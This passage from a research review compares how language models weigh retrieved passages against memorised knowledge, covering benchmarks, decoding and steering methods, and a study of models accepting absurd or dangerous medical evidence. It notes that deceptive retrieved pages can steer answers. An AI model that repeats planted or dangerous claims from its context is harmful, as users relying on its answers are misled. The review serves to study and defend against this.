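| PH3, towards memory | 27.6 | 82.8 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 3.1 | 81.4 |
| COIECD | 9.1 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 76.4 | 56.5 |
| ACD | 11.5 | 96.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 76.2 | 57.6 |

A better prompt raised the score on conflicting CounterFact items from 26% to 99% but added less than 2 points on conflicting NQ items. PH3 added 58 points on CounterFact and none on NQ. Hagström and colleagues say that prompting, PH3 and fine-tuning all brought models close to a perfect score on these CounterFact items. Their detailed results fully support this only for prompting, where every model scored above 92%. Fine-tuning left Qwen2.5 32B Instruct at 18%.

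The gains on CounterFact were large partly because its default prompt was poor. It contained only the statement and an unfinished sentence, while the prompts for NQ and DRUID included instructions and worked examples. Hagström and colleagues suspect that some techniques may help only when a bad prompt caused the problem.

### Gains on one kind of passage, losses on another

PH3 and ACD have nearly opposite effects in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. On CounterFact, PH3 in its context setting raised the score for conflicting passages from 36% to 96% but lowered the score for irrelevant ones from 79% to 17%, because the model now followed almost any statement it was given. ACD raised the score for irrelevant passages to 93% but cut the score for conflicting ones to 2%. This fits how ACD works. When the model has firmly memorised an answer, its prediction without the passage is very certain,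 and ACD gives that prediction more weight.

Averaged over models and passage types, each technique's net gain on NQ and DRUID was close to zero. Hagström and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between using relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones. This fits the NQ results but can't explain those on DRUID, where only about 17 of 4,302 items have an irrelevant passage. There, gains on some relevant passages are offset by losses on others. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct raised its score on accurate DRUID passages by 9 points and lowered it on conflicting ones by 44. Many of the conflicting items call for the answer "None", so fine-tuning may have made the model give a verdict too often.

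The averages also mask opposite effects on base and instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning raised the overall NQ score of all three base Qwen models by 4 to 13 points and lowered the score of all three instruction-tuned models by 2 to 7. The fine-tuned 7B base model slightly outscored the unmodified 32B one.

To show the trade-off directly, Hagström and colleagues list the combinations of model and technique that no other combination beats on both faithfulness (the average score on accurate and conflicting passages) and robustness (the score on irrelevant ones). Three of their four combinations for NQ are:

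| Model and technique | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 |

The list evidently leaves out the commercial models. On NQ, GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent procedure scored 63.9 for faithfulness and 76.0 for robustness, both higher than the last row. On CounterFact, it scored 97.8 and 94.0 with a better prompt. A capable model can apparently tell a relevant sentence from an irrelevant one when both are this simple, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, although every model tested on NQ still showed it.

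### What CUB implies for CaLE and related methods

CUB didn't test CaLE, Layer Fused Decoding, CoRect or ParamMute, so its results apply to them only by inference. ParamMute probably does poorly with irrelevant passages, since its fine-tuned model became extremely bad at predicting answers without a passage, and an irrelevant passage is little more help than none. Irrelevant passages may also mislead CoRect, because it gives a bonus to words that occur in the context when it chooses which word to protect.

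CaLE's effect is harder to predict because it strengthens whichever answer leads at the selected layer. With an irrelevant passage, the model would score well if the memorised answer leads at that layer and badly if a name from the passage leads instead. The outcome may therefore depend on the selected layer, and Yuan and colleagues chose their layers using only questions whose passages contained the answer.

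Running CaLE on CUB would settle this. Researchers would choose the layer and the amplification factor on CUB's separate development questions, which contain all three kinds of passage in equal numbers, and then report the score for each kind. They should also give the unmodified model the best available prompt, because CaLE's largest gains were on CounterFact, where the prompts were unfinished sentences, and CUB found that a better prompt accounted for most of the improvement in that format. For irrelevant passages, accuracy would be a useful second measure, because the binary score gives a model credit for keeping a wrong answer.

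### False and dangerous evidence

CUB counts repeating a false passage as a success. A better prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on conflicting CounterFact items from 2.6% to 100%, while its accuracy on the same items fell from 95.3% to zero. Few people would mind an error about a band's birthplace, but an error about medicine is more serious.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (January 2026) tested what models do with absurd or dangerous medical evidence. They started with 203 questions asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each question came with reports of the randomised trials that medical experts had used to answer it. They then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or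 illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. Everything else stayed the same, including the trial results. This produced 809 records.

The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and a 7-billion-parameter medical model. Each prompt contained no evidence, the evidence alone, or the evidence with an instruction either to be sceptical or to act as an experienced clinician. Models could always answer "uncertain".

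Without the trial reports, models chose "uncertain" more often for the replaced treatments than for the real ones, so they could partly distinguish the two. With the reports, they answered almost as if the treatment were real. In one record, the word "ladder" replaced the treatment in two HIV trials, and Llama 3.1 8B concluded that offering "ladder" to people who had tested positive significantly increased their uptake of antiretroviral drugs. Even with the sceptical prompt, replacing the treatment raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Larger models and medically trained models were not noticeably more cautious. A search of 1,600 sampled responses found no refusals.

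The written reasoning rarely mentioned the problem. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses with evidence did not indicate that anything was odd. Some responses explained the oddity away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat material that the body could perhaps absorb.

Mo and colleagues also traced how Qwen2.5 7B represented "toaster" as it read the altered trial reports. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of isolated terms to distinguish everyday objects from treatments, then applied it to every mention of "toaster" in the reports. After about six mentions, the classifier firmly labeled "toaster" a treatment. This didn't happen when they inserted the word at random into other medical text, so the shift seems to depend on how the reports used the word, not just on the medical setting. This analysis covers only one word in one model.

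They then tried two remedies on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the evidence for anything implausible or dangerous, and its warnings went into the prompt with the evidence. In the other, the model answered from memory first, then received that answer along with the evidence. Both remedies made the models mention implausibility more often in their reasoning and choose "uncertain" slightly more often. But the models tended to accept the evidence even when the prompt included a warning that it violated common sense.

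Mo and colleagues conclude that adding text to the prompt isn't enough and that the solution probably lies in training. Their results suggest this is because a warning is just one more piece of text alongside several trial reports that all treat the toaster as a treatment. The model's own earlier answer may not do much to offset those reports either. When GPT-5 mini had no evidence about heroin and feeding intolerance, it chose "uncertain" because it had no trial data, and hardly because nobody should give heroin to patients. If the smaller models reasoned the same way, the trial reports would have supplied the evidence they had said was missing.

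"Uncertain" may not always be the right answer here. Someone who asks what a set of trials found may want to know just that, and a made-up word could easily look like the name of a new drug. The case for doubt is much stronger with mustard gas. Reporting such a result without comment seems clearly wrong, and most of the models did that.

Small models are just as easy to mislead about ordinary facts. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three of them with passages containing a planted wrong answer and prompts that allowed them to decline. Of the 2,350 answers they gave anyway, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right. The last figure may be low partly because the models couldn't have answered some of the questions from memory. They got 53% to 73% of these questions right when they had the correct passage, but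 this doesn't show how many they could have answered without it.

### Following by default or judging first

The main argument for following the context by default is that people supply documents to get answers from them. If a contract sets a notice period of 45 days when 30 is usual, a model that answers 30 because it seems more plausible has made the mistake that retrieval was supposed to prevent, and the user may never find out. A model that reliably follows its documents is also easier to manage, since its operator can correct an error by correcting the document. And the model's memory is unreliable for anything that happened after its training.

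The argument for judging context before following it is that retrieval systems return web pages that are wrong, out of date or written to deceive, as well as documents a model should follow, such as contracts. If a model follows everything it retrieves, whoever wrote a page can control its answers. In medicine, the harm from a bad answer can far exceed the benefit of a good one.

Accuracies from Liu and colleagues show roughly how good the documents have to be. On trivia questions, Llama 3 8B was right 70.8% of the time with no passage, 88.8% with a correct one and 35.8% with a falsified one. If a share $p$ of the passages is correct and the rest are falsified, supplying them improves accuracy only if

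$$0.888\,p + 0.358\,(1-p) > 0.708$$

which means that $p$ must be above 66%. If the bad passages are merely irrelevant, accuracy with them is 57.9% and the threshold falls to about 42%. These thresholds apply to trivia, which the model often knows already. For a question about a client's files, accuracy without a passage would be close to zero, and almost any retrieval is better than none.

So there is probably no single right default. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2025 study for a similar point, that a model should follow the document if the task concerns only the document and resist it if the task calls for the model's own knowledge. The contract and the mustard gas trial differ in this way. The contract determines the notice period, whereas a trial report is only evidence about whether a treatment works, which a reader can weigh against other evidence.

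A model can also give the answer in the passage and mention that it conflicts with what the model learned in training. This seems like the best response for many uses, but neither exact match nor CUB's binary score measures whether the model mentions the conflict.

### Deciding question by question

If no default suits every question, a system has to decide each time whether to rely on the passage. One approach is to rely on it only when the model's own answer is unlikely to be right. Liu and colleagues' classifiers, published in October 2025, predict whether the model's answer is right from its internal activations at the first token of the answer, with an accuracy of about 75%. The improvement over always guessing the more common outcome varies a lot by model. On the trivia questions, the classifier was 75.9% accurate for Llama 3 8B, compared with 69.9% for guessing, and 78.2% accurate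 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 56.7%. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer did better than the classifier, at 78.9%.

These classifiers only saw answers given without a passage, so they can suggest that memory is unreliable but not that a particular passage is any better. For that, Liu and colleagues built a separate score:

$$\Psi = \text{ECS} - \lambda\,\text{PKS}$$

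ECS is the similarity between the model's final hidden state and the parts of the passage it attends to most. PKS measures how much the feed-forward layers change the prediction, the same quantity Layer Fused Decoding uses to choose a layer. The constant $\lambda$ puts the two on the same scale. The score was higher for a correct passage than for a falsified version of it in 79.2% of cases, averaged over four models. The models' stated confidence with each passage identified the correct one only about 20% of the time.

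A random guess would be right half the time, so 20% looks suspiciously low. This is probably because models often gave both passages the same confidence, and Liu and colleagues counted ties as failures. A more practical problem is that a real system has only one passage, not a correct and a falsified version to compare. It would need a threshold for the score, which comparing pairs doesn't provide.

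Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, avoid judging the passage on its own. Their system has the model answer twice, with and without the retrieved passages, and then chooses between the two answers. Let $y_c$ be the answer with the passages and $y_m$ the answer from memory. The system computes the average log-probability per token of each answer given the question alone ($\ell_q$), the passages alone ($\ell_c$) and both together ($\ell_{qc}$). It then calculates

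$$M = \big[\ell_q(y_c) - \ell_q(y_m)\big] + \tfrac12\Big[\big(\ell_{qc}(y_c) - \ell_c(y_c)\big) - \big(\ell_{qc}(y_m) - \ell_c(y_m)\big)\Big]$$

and chooses $y_c$ if $M$ is above −1.5. The first bracket is strongly negative when memory firmly rejects the retrieved answer. The second is positive when the question and the passages together support the retrieved answer more than the passages alone do. This is meant to filter out names that are merely prominent in the text.

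Suppose the model answers "Apple" from memory and "Google" with the passage:

| | Question alone | Passage alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Google" | −3.0 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| "Apple" | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The first bracket is −2.5. The second is 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6, and half of that is 0.8. $M$ is therefore −1.7, so the system keeps "Apple". If the log-probability of "Google" given the question alone were −2.0 instead of −3.0, $M$ would be −0.7 and the system would choose "Google".

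On two sets of multi-step questions, TrustMargin gave Llama 3.1 8B an average F1 of 42.6, compared with 37.3 for always using the memory answer and 36.3 for always using the retrieved one. Always choosing the better answer would have scored about 50. TrustMargin chose good retrieved answers 76% of the time and good memory answers 60% of the time. It needs no training, but it must generate two answers and score each under three prompts.

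TrustMargin and Liu and colleagues' score probably share a weakness, because both depend partly on whether the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. On ordinary trivia questions, agreement is a good sign because the model's memory is usually right and the falsified passages contradict it. But a passage that corrects an outdated memory produces the same internal disagreement as one that contradicts a correct memory. A system built on these signals could therefore reject the documents that CaLE and similar methods are designed to make the model use. Tests on facts that changed after training would show how serious this problem is.

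CUB's multi-agent procedure made a mistake of this kind. When Qwen2.5 7B Instruct judged whether CounterFact passages were relevant, it accepted only 11% of the conflicting ones, often on the grounds that they were untrue. GPT-4.1 accepted 82%.

### Intervening only when there is a conflict

A system could also intervene only when it detects a disagreement between sources, which would avoid some of the harm that blanket interventions do on ordinary questions. COIECD does this word by word, but in CUB it lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on conflicting CounterFact passages from 26% to 9%, so its detector or its intervention worked badly there.

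*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a version for hidden states, in models that process both images and text. At each step of the reply, a trained classifier estimates the amount of conflict, $q_t$. The method changes the hidden state only if this exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$h'_t = \begin{cases} h_t + \lambda v & \text{if } q_t > \delta\\ h_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

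The vector $v$ can point away from conflict in general, towards the image, or towards whichever source is reliable. The last option requires examples where researchers already know which source is reliable. Running the classifier at every step also adds some computation.

The same design should work for text alone, since Lou and colleagues' steering vector can push a model towards the context or towards its memorised answers. Adding the vector with a positive sign raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of memorised answers on NQ-Swap from 33.7% to 56.8%. A detector could in principle decide both whether to steer and which way. Steering towards the context is less useful when the evidence is strong. At the highest of four evidence levels, the model already gave the context's answer 73.5% of the time, and steering added only 1.3 points.

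Detecting a conflict seems to be easier than answering correctly despite it. Yang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to tell contradictory sets of passages from consistent ones. For most kinds of conflict, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) exceeded 0.85 in the middle or late layers. Yet the model made little use of this information, answering correctly only 27.5% of the time when some of the passages contained misinformation.

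Yang and colleagues then compared two ways of steering the model. The first strengthened its overall reliance on context and raised accuracy on misinformation to 31.8%. The second pushed the hidden state towards the average of the states that each passage produces on its own, to counteract the model's preference for the first passage, and raised accuracy to 35.4%. With a larger model, GPT-OSS 20B, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.6% with the first method and 56.0% with the second. The first method did better only with GPT-OSS on questions about facts that change over time (65.5% against 64.1%), where a model has to take every dated passage into account. Relying more on context is of limited use when the context contains both the right answer and the wrong one.

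Training is the remaining option, and the one Mo and colleagues recommend. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (August 2026) pointed out that a model trained only to resist misleading text can end up ignoring all text, and would still look robust in most tests. They wrote four versions of each reasoning problem, with no added context or with misleading, correct or irrelevant context. They then trained models to prefer the right response, using equal numbers of each version. This substantially reduced the number of problems that a model solved without added context but got wrong with misleading context, and it preserved accuracy in the other three conditions. The method relies on people who know which contexts are misleading, so the judgement about what to trust comes from outside the model.
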